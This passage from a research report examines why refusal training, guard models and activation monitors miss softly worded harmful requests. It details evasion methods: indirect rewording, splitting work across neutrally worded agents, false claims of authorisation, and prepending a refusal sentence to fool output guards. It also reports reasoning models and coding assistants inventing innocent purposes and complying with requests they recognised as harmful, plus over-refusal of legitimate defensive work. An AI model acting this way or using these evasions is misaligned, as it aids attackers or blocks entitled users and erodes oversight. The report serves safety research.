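Mishra and colleagues found a similar overlap between monitors and the models they protect. They tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 open-weight models, using harmful requests with altered style, persuasive arguments or jailbreak-like framing. The models' own refusals caught 32% of the harmful requests, with a false-positive rate of about 4.5%. At the same false-positive rate, monitors that were largely independent of a model's refusals did no better overall, while reading the activations just before the reply caught 44%. But those readings largely tracked whether the model was about to refuse. They could detect a near-refusal that didn't show in the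 final text, but not a harmful request that the model was fully willing to answer.

Llama Guard 3 caught about 40% in the same study, so a separately trained guard did help there. In Karne's study, Llama Guard 3 had been the weakest of the four guards. The two studies used different rewordings and false-positive rates, and a guard's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in another.

Karne's guards check only the request, and a guard that checks the output might still detect a harmful answer to a polite question. But output guards can also be sensitive to wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased a language model's replies and used six open guard models to score their safety. In one example, on a scale where 1 is safest, a plain refusal scored 0.98, while a refusal that mentioned "unsafe conversations" scored 0.41 and counted as unsafe.

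At least one paraphrase changed the verdict on 36% to 75% of the replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard. Judging by the percentages, some of these groups probably contained only a handful of replies. Pinneri and Louizos did not test whether output guards miss harmful answers to softly worded requests. Running Karne's requests through both input and output guards would be more informative.

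### Why standard tests hide the problem

Developers usually test monitors on benchmarks, and the harmful requests in popular benchmarks tend to make their intent obvious. In Karne's study, the rewriting model classed 335 of the 647 original requests as blunt, 298 as direct and only 14 as indirect. Gemma answered just 60 of the originals, so a test using the published wording would have made Gemma look much safer than the rewrites did.

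Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited HarmBench and another widely used benchmark, AdvBench. They found unusually many words with openly bad connotations, such as "steal", and phrases such as "without getting caught". They argue that even attackers with little skill rarely incriminate themselves like this, because such language easily triggers safeguards.

The audit also found many near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of each pair of requests, with 1 as the maximum. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests scored 0.95 or higher against another request. With a looser cutoff of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In HarmBench, only 16% of requests were duplicates at the looser cutoff. When a benchmark repeats much the same request dozens of times, a model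 that has learned to refuse a few stock phrases can score very well.

When Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming words, ten models, including closed ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, complied with most of the requests.

### Readings from inside the models

To investigate why Gemma and the monitors failed on the same requests, Karne looked at their activations. Karne averaged the activations for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless ones, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new request's position along that direction is its "harm reading", expressed in standard deviations across ordinary harmless prompts.

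In Gemma, the average reading for refused requests rose from 3.1 with indirect wording to 4.9 with blunt wording, while the average for answered requests stayed between 1.2 and 1.5. The 344 flipped requests are the most informative because each can be compared in two forms. Their readings were on average 3.8 lower in the softer version, which Gemma answered, than in the blunt one. Latent Guard uses the same measure with a threshold of 2.1, which lies between the averages for answered and refused requests, so it mostly flags what Gemma refuses.

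Qwen3Guard showed the same pattern, although it is a separate model with a different purpose. Its readings for the flipped requests fell by 2.1 between the two versions. The units differ between models, so this does not mean the guard was less affected.

These are correlations, and softer wording might lower the readings without causing the guard's mistakes. Karne therefore changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, a technique called steering. For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average shift in activations from the indirect version to the blunt one. From the other half, Karne took indirect requests that Gemma had answered and, without changing their text, added this shift to the guard's activations as it processed them.

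Without steering, Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these requests. It flagged 91% with half of the average shift and all of them with the full shift. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so disturbance alone does not explain the increase.

Two further tests help separate bluntness from harm. In one, Karne removed the part of the shift that lay along the guard's harm direction. Adding the full remaining shift still raised the flag rate to 85%, while the harm reading barely moved. In the other, Karne calculated the shift from 450 harmless prompts written in the same three styles. Moving activations toward bluntness with this shift raised the flag rate to 96%.

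This is good evidence that Qwen3Guard treats explicitness itself as a sign of harm. But Karne steered only one guard, and this method may miss some of the information about harm in the activations. The published steering results also cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the same steering makes the guard flag harmless ones.

Meguimtsop and Acuna complicate the explanation, at least for models that answer users. In separate conversations, they asked their eight models whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct. The models said yes for 91% of the most covert requests, so they could evidently recognize the problem despite the soft wording. Yet they refused only 33% of those requests when asked to do the work.

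The 91% figure somewhat overstates the models' ability to recognize misconduct, because they also saw it in about a quarter of the benign requests. Asking directly about misconduct may also prompt a model to look for it. Still, the gap between recognizing misconduct and refusing to help with it was large for some models. GPT-4o complied with 72.5% of the requests that it had identified as misconduct, across all four problematic wordings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9%.

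Instructing the models to assess each request before responding raised refusals of the most covert requests from 33% to 76%, and of benign requests from 2% to 6%. One explanation that may reconcile this with Karne's results is that wording affects whether a model checks for harm, as well as whether it detects harm when it does check. Neither study tests this directly.

### Training a guard on all three wordings

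If a guard has learned to rely on explicitness, different training examples might correct it. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Gemma had answered 105 of the test requests in their indirect form, and Qwen3Guard caught 24% of those before retraining.

Training on the 450 requests in their original wording raised this to 42%. In the first version of the repair, Karne trained the guard on all three wordings of each request, labelled unsafe, together with ordinary harmless prompts. Recall on the answered requests rose to 98%, but the guard now also flagged 16% of harmless requests that Karne had put into indirect wording. Every training example in that style had been labelled "unsafe", so the guard had learned to treat the style itself as a sign of an unsafe request.

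The final version adds 450 harmless prompts, labelled safe, in the same three wordings. Both labels now appear with every style, so style alone no longer reveals the label. False positives on indirect harmless requests fell to 1.1%, and recall dropped to 89%. A developer would almost certainly prefer this version because harmful requests are so rare.

Models still refused some harmless questions that contained alarming words, a kind of false positive with a longer history. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such questions, along with 200 unsafe ones for contrast. For example, a programmer who asks how to "kill a Python process" wants to stop a program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions, and GPT-4 refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attributed these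 errors to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to certain words regardless of the sentence's meaning. Karne's requests expose the opposite error, in which a model accepts a harmful request that is worded innocuously.

The following table shows how the retrained guards performed on both kinds of harmless text. For the variant in the last row, training also included harmless requests with alarming words, in all three wordings, and penalized the guard whenever its verdict on harmless text drifted from what it was before training.

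| Training of Qwen3Guard | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless text | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus alarming harmless words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

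Training on harmful requests in their original form gave even worse results on XSTest (second row), so the three wordings did not cause the problem. The original requests presumably did worse because words like "kill" appeared almost entirely under the unsafe label.

Karne also tried the more obvious remedy of adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, taken from a test of over-refusal called OR-Bench. This reduced false positives on XSTest only from 9.4% to 8.3%, and it lowered average recall on 24 other sets of harmful requests from 55% to 44%, no better than the original guard. When Karne added the same prompts to the training data for the guard trained on the original wordings, its recall on answered requests fell to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect and were all labeled "safe", so the guard apparently learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign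 of safety. A developer trying to reduce over-refusal could easily make this mistake.

But the variant in the last row had lower recall on requests framed with persuasive arguments than the version without the extra data and penalty (23% versus 36%). The original guard caught only 8% of them.

The 89% figure comes from favourable conditions. The test requests were not in the guard's training data, but they came from the same benchmarks as the training requests, and the same model had rewritten them. On the 24 other sets, average recall rose from 44% to 55%, a much smaller gain. Retraining Llama Guard 3 in the same way produced a similar pattern, with more false alarms. Its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 91%, but it flagged 30% of the harmless XSTest questions, or 13% when retrained with the extra data and penalty.

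### From general harms to debugging

Karne repeated the main test with Qwen3-32B, another open-weight model. It answered 27 of the blunt requests and 482 of the indirect ones, so the effect is not limited to Gemma. The studies by Meguimtsop and Acuna and by Golchin and Wetter included closed models and also found that wording strongly affected refusals. The evidence on monitors is narrower, because all seven of Karne's monitors use open-weight models. None is the private classifier that a company such as Anthropic runs around its best model, and those classifiers may do better or worse on reworded requests.

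Very little of the evidence concerns computer security. Only 37 of Karne's 647 requests fell into the cyber category, and Gemma answered about 21 of them when they were worded indirectly. Pooled recall across the four guards was 1.18 times as high on refused cyber requests as on answered ones, compared with 1.56 for all categories. Llama Guard 3 caught none of the answered cyber requests, while WildGuard caught a larger share of the answered ones than of the refused ones. With so few requests, a few different verdicts could change these results.

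The cyber requests also differ from ordinary debugging. All of Karne's requests began as openly harmful, and even the indirect versions had to leave enough clues for a careful reader to recognize the same aim. Retraining can teach a guard to pick up those clues, but an instruction to fix some code, sent on its own, may contain none. Karne's judges could not have confirmed harmful intent in such a request, so Karne would have had no sound basis for labelling it.

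## What refusal training teaches a model to detect

Refusal training starts with requests that people have labelled harmful. Requests with an openly stated bad purpose are the easiest to label, so they probably make up much of the training data. A model can learn from these examples how harmful requests are usually worded without learning much about what makes them harmful.

### A rule that fits the examples

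Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut learning in deep neural networks*, call this kind of mistake shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that works well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions, such as real use. Animals learn shortcuts too. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The researchers had first thought the rats were telling apart subtle shades of colour, which surprised them because rats see colour poorly.

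Suppose a developer trains a model on a thousand requests for help breaking into library websites, each paired with a refusal, and a thousand ordinary programming requests, each paired with a helpful answer. For each example, training adjusts the model slightly to make the paired response more likely. Nearly all the harmful requests contain words like "hack" or "steal", and hardly any of the harmless ones do, so a model that reacts to those words will soon respond correctly to almost every example. It could also work out what each piece of code would let a stranger do, but that is harder to learn, and once reacting to the words is enough, few errors remain for training to correct.

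A model that has learned to refuse requests based on certain words gets an excellent score when the developer tests it on new requests from the same sources, because those words still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The rule fails when an attacker leaves those words out or a programmer uses them innocently.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, produced an extreme case of the second failure. They took "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which rarely refuse anything, and trained them on harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. After this training, the Llama model refused 99% of a set of harmless requests about the database language SQL, up from 0.8%, and 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from none.

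Xue and colleagues blame refusals of harmless requests on the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help making a fake testimonial video might begin with "Can you help me", and the model learns to associate those words with refusing. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. In one training setup, the Llama model refused 71% of these harmless versions, up from 4% before training. The rate fell to 45% when GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions to resemble the originals less.

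Words such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous elsewhere but are routine in SQL. School mathematics problems contain few such words, yet the model refused nearly as many of them, so the general phrasing of the requests probably mattered too.

Replacing the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones reduced refusals to 5% for SQL and 1% for mathematics. But the model also complied with 2% to 8% of the requests in three harmful test sets, up from at most 1.4%. This is causal evidence that the choice of harmless examples affects what a model learns to refuse, and it agrees with Karne's experience of retraining a guard. How often a model refuses harmless requests also depends on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them, the Llama model refused only 2% of the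 SQL requests even with the ordinary instructions. A refusal rate of 99% is also far above what users of commercial models experience.

Activation probes can also learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were over 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they were trained on. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content in the requests with something innocent but kept the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these requests, but at most 17% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. Both rewritten versions were harmless, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

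The same probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions, such as the one about killing a Python process, as harmful. However, each probe learned from just one harmful and one harmless collection, so it could easily have learned a shortcut, such as differences in wording. A program that only counted words and short phrases could usually separate the same collections with over 95% accuracy. Companies that train probes on more varied data may get better results.

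### Two explanations from 2023

In 2023, soon after users found ways to make early versions of ChatGPT misbehave, researchers were looking for general reasons why safety training fails. Two explanations they proposed that year are still influential.

One reason safety training can fail is mismatched generalization, in which a model has abilities in areas that the training does not reach. A model learns to program from an enormous amount of code but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it may be able to do harm in situations unlike those examples. This can happen through shortcut learning, where a model learns to react to certain words and so does not learn to refuse harmful requests that lack them.

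The other is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and be helpful, but also to refuse harmful requests. When these goals conflict, the response depends on which tendency is stronger for that request.

Both explanations could apply to "fix this code". Models presumably see many requests to repair code during training, nearly all with helpful answers, and nothing in the instruction would strengthen the tendency to refuse. But neither explanation shows whether a model that complies failed to detect the harm or detected it and complied anyway. To find out, researchers have examined models' activations.

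### Directions in activation space

If an activation were a list of only two numbers, each request would correspond to a point on a map, and a direction in activation space would be a compass direction. If harmful requests mostly lie north-east of harmless ones, a harm reading like Karne's measures how far north-east a new request lies, and steering moves the point. Real models use thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

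*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At many points in each model's processing, the researchers calculated the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusals best.

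The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but refused far fewer when the researchers removed the part of their activations along this direction. Increasing the activations along this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

The researchers changed the activations and kept the instructions the same, so their results show that the direction causally controls refusal. They don't show which features of a request normally push the activations in that direction. The method also requires access to the model's internals, whereas Amazon's researchers changed only their prompts.

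Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for directions that control refusal, instead of calculating a single direction from averages, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They found several that work independently of one another, as well as regions in which every direction affects refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. These corresponded to clearly different directions in the model's activations, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions similarly made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its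 refusal. Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the incomplete requests and those beyond its abilities.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, using 100 harmful instructions that the models normally refused. It found that the written reasoning and the activations each contributed to the refusal. Changing the activations had less effect when the original reasoning was kept.

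### Detecting harm and complying anyway

A direction that controls refusal does not necessarily represent harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal at different points in the text that a model reads. They compared activations at the last token of the user's message with activations at the last of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it.

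The most useful cases were harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. For the accepted harmful requests, the activations at the end of the user's message resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the tokens added after it, they resembled those for requests that the model was going to answer. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations seemed to represent harm first and the decision to refuse slightly later.

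This is a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment. They showed the model a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model answered no. When they pushed its activations along the harm direction, it generally changed its answer to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction usually left the answer unchanged, although the same push makes a model refuse when it is given the request directly. According to their conference slides, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

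A safeguarded model can therefore fail by not detecting the harm in a request, or by detecting it and complying anyway. Better training examples might help with the first problem. For the second, a monitor could read the harm direction and intervene when the model does not refuse. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard to do this. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) proposes training models so that the harm and refusal directions work together.

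Latent Guard did much worse in Karne's study, where harm readings fell as the wording became softer. Karne's indirect requests only implied the harmful act, whereas a persuasive request can still name it and add a reason to help. Models may therefore often detect the harm in persuasive requests and comply anyway, but miss it in indirect ones.

The harm direction may also partly measure something other than harm. Zhao and colleagues take their reading at the last token of the message, which may be only a punctuation mark. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used the same kind of reading on models from 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of that last token explained the readings. After the researchers corrected for this, readings from models trained in the same way still had an average correlation of 0.74, so some signal remained, but this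 does not show that the signal represents harm. A LessWrong post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, adds that different kinds of harm do not share one direction and that such directions can pick up superficial features of the wording.

Meguimtsop and Acuna's work on misconduct requests provides separate behavioural evidence that models can recognize a problem and still comply. An experiment on reasoning models shows one way this can happen.

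### Models that supply an innocent purpose

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. Developers often make one by further training an ordinary chat model on mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that this harmless training can undo much of a model's refusal training. The resulting models often invented an innocent reason for a user's harmful request and then complied.

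Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Three were different sizes of s1.1, two had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the others were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Nemotron model from Nvidia, rStar-Coder, which was trained on code, and UniReason, which was trained on mathematics. They gave each model the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, one of the collections Karne used, without disguising them.

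The original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts, and the reasoning models to 60–95%. In 20–60% of those harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained at least one sentence that explained the harm away. For example, one model that was asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others assumed the user was a student or was writing fiction.

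GPT-5 identified these sentences. Yong and Bach checked 250 chains of thought by hand and found that about 94% of the chains GPT-5 had flagged contained such reasoning, and that GPT-5 had missed 7% of the chains that contained it. The count of harmful answers is less strict. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 2, which means one useful detail in a mostly unhelpful answer, was enough to count as harmful.

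The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before the model complied. When Yong and Bach asked the models whether each prompt was safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe.

Yong and Bach then examined the activations of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model in 102 hand-labelled cases. They measured one direction for willingness to comply and another for perceived harm. After a sentence that made an innocent assumption, the compliance reading rose by 3.1 on average and the harm reading fell by 2.9.

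To check whether the sentence caused the change, they kept all the earlier reasoning and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer explained the harm away. With the new sentence, the readings barely moved (-0.2 for compliance and +0.1 for harm). In a further test, they left the innocent assumption in place but raised the harm reading again, and the model refused more often the more they raised it. Together these tests are good causal evidence for this one model. The harm reading also dropped when they calculated the direction differently, although the two methods disagreed about whether the model had represented the prompts as harmful to begin with.

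This mechanism explains only some of the failures. Mathematics training had already made the s1.1 model more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning, and many harmful answers came without an innocent assumption before them.

Yong and Bach retrained the s1.1 model with only 50 extra examples, in which the chain of thought identifies the relevant safety policy, explains why the request breaks it and ends in a refusal. The model's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT prompts fell from 80% to 5%, with no loss of ability in mathematics or science. A Llama model's rate fell from 82% to 8%. On a separate collection of jailbreak prompts, the retrained models still gave harmful answers 20% and 25% of the time. In about 37% of the cases where the retrained s1.1 model answered safely, it continued to invent innocent reasons but refused anyway.

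The high failure rates probably do not apply to the leading commercial models, whose developers include safety in the later stages of training. The tendency to assume an innocent purpose is also usually desirable, because someone who asks a model to fix a broken program almost always wants a working program. In Yong and Bach's tests, safety reasoning could expose the contradiction between this assumption and the prompt, but a request like "Fix this code" does not contradict the assumption.

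### Guards that mistake a refusal for a safe answer

Guard models that read answers can also learn shortcuts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of labelled answers used to train guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful".

These labels are mostly correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But an answer can contain a sentence of refusal and then give harmful instructions, and the collections include almost no such answers. A guard could therefore learn that any expression of refusal makes an answer safe.

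To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a sentence declining the request to the start of each of 282 harmful answers. They tried three such sentences, and three unrelated ones for comparison. The table shows how often at least one sentence of each type changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful.

| Guard model | Training data | Changed by a refusal sentence | Changed by an unrelated sentence |
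|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The harmful content was identical in each comparison, so the added sentence caused the changes. The link with the training data is only a correlation, because the guards also differ in size and design, but a causal link is plausible. Aegis 2.0 added 5,200 safe answers that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative, which makes refusal wording a less reliable sign of safety. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data is undisclosed, also showed the shortcut. Smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

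Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard responsible for the shortcut. In seven guards, they identified a set of internal components, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, and switched them off. On average, the share of answers affected by a refusal sentence fell from 16% to 3%. The guards that report whether an answer is a refusal still did so about as well, which suggests that recognizing a refusal and treating it as proof of safety depend partly on different components.

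The refusal sentences in these tests were all added artificially, but models sometimes write similar answers themselves. In one of Yong and Bach's examples, the s1.1 model first called a request illegal and unethical, then gave step-by-step instructions. A guard with this shortcut might let such an answer through, although neither study tested this.

### How far the evidence reaches technical requests

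Few of these experiments involved programming, and the ones that did mostly used harmless requests.

| Study | Causal evidence | Correlational evidence | Technical material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Changing one direction changes refusals | None central to the claim | No separate test |
| Zhao and colleagues | Changing the harm direction changes judgments of harm | Harm and refusal appear at different points in the text | No separate test |
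| Xue and colleagues | Changing the harmless training examples changes refusals | Refused requests resemble the harmless parts of harmful ones | Harmless SQL requests |
| Wang and colleagues | Rephrasing harmless requests changes a probe's verdict | Counting words works nearly as well as a probe | A few harmless questions |
| Yong and Bach | Innocent assumptions lower one model's harm reading | Similar reasoning appears in other models | Training on code, but general test prompts |
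| Feng and colleagues | A refusal sentence changes a guard's verdict | Vulnerability varies with training data | No separate test |

The SQL and XSTest results show that safeguards can mistake technical language for harm. None of the six studies separately tested the opposite mistake on code, where a model answers a plainly worded request that would help an attacker. Shortcut learning predicts that mistake, but the evidence for applying this prediction to debugging comes mainly from experiments on other subjects.

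Anthropic could investigate the Fable case more directly by comparing the model's activations on the same code under the two instructions. If the harm reading is high for the security review and low for "fix this code", the wording probably affected what the model detected. If it is high for both, the model detected something in the code and complied anyway. Low readings for both would suggest that the refusal came from a separate classifier or from the word "security" triggering refusal directly.

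## Records of real use by defenders and attackers

The experiments described so far used requests that researchers had collected, written or reworded. In real use, people often say who they are and why they want help, and some of them lie. Records exist of prompts from students defending systems in a competition and from people breaking into systems, and the two sets seem to conflict. In the competition, models refused prompts that claimed permission for the work more often than prompts that didn't, but attackers often seemed to need little more than such a claim to get help.

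### A student cyber-defence competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live computer systems from professional testers who try to break in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the event, each a single question to a language model with no follow-up. All the students had permission to do this work, so the models' refusals count as over-refusal. Some refusals would still be understandable. For example, one student asked for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, which an attacker would also want.

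The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. They most often refused prompts about system hardening (43.8%) and malware analysis (34.3%). System hardening means changing a machine's settings to make it harder to attack. The models refused no requests for help with reading logs.

Campbell and colleagues also searched the prompts for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained at least one of these words and 11.2% of the rest. The paper describes the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they are not matched pairs, so students who wrote "exploit" may have asked for riskier things. Rewriting the same prompts without the words would test this, but the paper gives results only for rewrites that removed claims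 of permission.

The refusal rates are probably too high as well, because a program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list. Most were phrases like "I'm unable to", but the list also included warnings that something is "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" a purpose, and a helpful answer about malware might contain either. Three of the researchers read 200 answers and classed 35% as refusals, while the program had classed 50% that way. The error may well be largest for malware questions and prompts with attack-related words, because answers to those are most likely to include a warning.

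### Forbidden words or similar meaning

Campbell and colleagues doubt that the models were reacting to a simple list of words. To investigate, they trained classifiers to predict whether a model would refuse a prompt. One classifier used only information about whether the prompt contained attack-related words or a claim of permission. Another used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists.

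Each classifier's score is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The classifier based on embeddings scored 0.827, the one based on keywords 0.572, and the one based on type of task only 0.569. The low score for type of task suggests that the kinds of work with very high refusal rates made up a small part of the data.

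Refused prompts also tended to resemble one another. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts most similar to a refused one were also refused, compared with about 12% of prompts overall. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models learn a broad region of meaning near harmful content, and that many defensive requests fall inside it.

This is plausible, but the keyword score is weaker evidence than it seems. The published rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained any of the 11 words, so around 250 of the 291 refusals were for prompts with none of them. Words missing from most refused prompts can't predict refusals well, even if models react strongly to them when they appear. The low score therefore rules out these 11 words as the main cause of refusals, but it doesn't rule out a reaction to wording in general, because embeddings also reflect vocabulary and phrasing. A classifier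 that counted every word in the prompts would have been a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues found that such a classifier did nearly as well as one based on a model's activations.

If Campbell and colleagues are right, "fix this code" succeeded partly because it left out the word "security" and partly because the whole instruction resembles everyday programming requests.

### Refusals by newer models

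More recent tests suggest that models now over-refuse mainly when requests are openly about vulnerabilities. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten current models 430 pieces of vulnerable software, most of them with publicly known flaws. For each piece, they asked the model to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and build an exploit, each in a fresh session. The first request resembles the security review that Fable refused.

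GPT-6 Astra refused five of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half. Both models and three other GPT models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including requests for 157 proofs of concept that security experts had judged to be far from a usable attack. The three open-weight models in the test together refused 15 of 3,870 requests.

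Almost all the refusals by closed models (99.5%) came from the companies' filters, which either stopped the request or passed it to another model. In the competition data, the models wrote the refusals themselves. The filters may be hiding similar behaviour in the newer models, because a model can't decline a request that a filter has already stopped. Still, a defender who gets a refusal today is probably dealing with a separate classifier, and what researchers learned about refusal training in 2024 may not apply to it.

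Models answer ordinary security questions much more often. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. In one set of 25 questions with a clearly legitimate purpose, the models gave full answers in 199 of 200 cases. When the purpose or the user's permission was unclear, they gave full answers 75% of the time.

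Refusals can hinder defenders. After intruders broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data from the breach, which delayed the response, according to *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter from Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI had been running in a security evaluation. Saebo and colleagues recount that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models that it could run itself. *The safety penalty*, also from Cisco Talos, advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. If many teams published such figures, they would provide a refusal rate for current models on defenders' real work, which the competition data can't.

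### Logs that attackers left exposed

Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep a history of prompts on the user's machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), some hackers accidentally exposed theirs online, and Cisco Talos collected them. Talos published its analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, in August 2026. The report presents ten case studies but does not give the number of logs or users in the collection. The amount of evidence varies widely between cases. One rests on 64 sessions, and another on two very long sessions in which the assistant took more than 4,200 actions. For a third, Talos recovered only instruction files, tools and output, with no conversation.

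The tricks Talos found were unsophisticated. Most of the time the user said the work was allowed, and the model complied. Others claimed to own the machines involved, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. Some users also split a project across several sessions, exploiting a weakness in current refusal methods that Linder and colleagues also point out.

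One group built a framework of more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow task described in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign that any model objected. This fits Karne's finding that softer wording gets more answers, but nobody ran the same tasks in blunt wording for comparison, so dividing up the work might have been enough to prevent objections without the neutral wording.

The models did not always comply. One asked for proof of authorization before it would test a company's systems, and another refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission. An assistant helping a man build a tool for flooding websites with traffic began to object once it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 televisions belonging to strangers, but it had already written the basic tool. Another user who could not persuade a safeguarded model switched to one without safeguards,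 which did the work.

In one case, involving a bulk email operation, the assistant first objected that the recipients had never signed up for the sender's service and that the messages were close to phishing. It withdrew the objection after the user claimed that the recipients had all been members of an old website. The names of the data files pointed to other companies' customers, but the assistant suggested that the names were just internal labels, an explanation the user had not offered. Yong and Bach saw open-weight reasoning models invent innocent purposes in much the same way. Here an assistant did so in real use, building on a user's false claim.

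The models may have been right to believe some of the users in the logs who said they were testing a system, but Talos often could not determine whether those users had permission. One user had written out the rules of a real bug bounty, including which machines were off limits, and seemed to be a legitimate researcher. Another appeared to do genuine consulting work but also tried passwords on a shared server that he had acknowledged did not belong to his target.

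### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A company that runs a model can see activity that never turns up on an exposed machine. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

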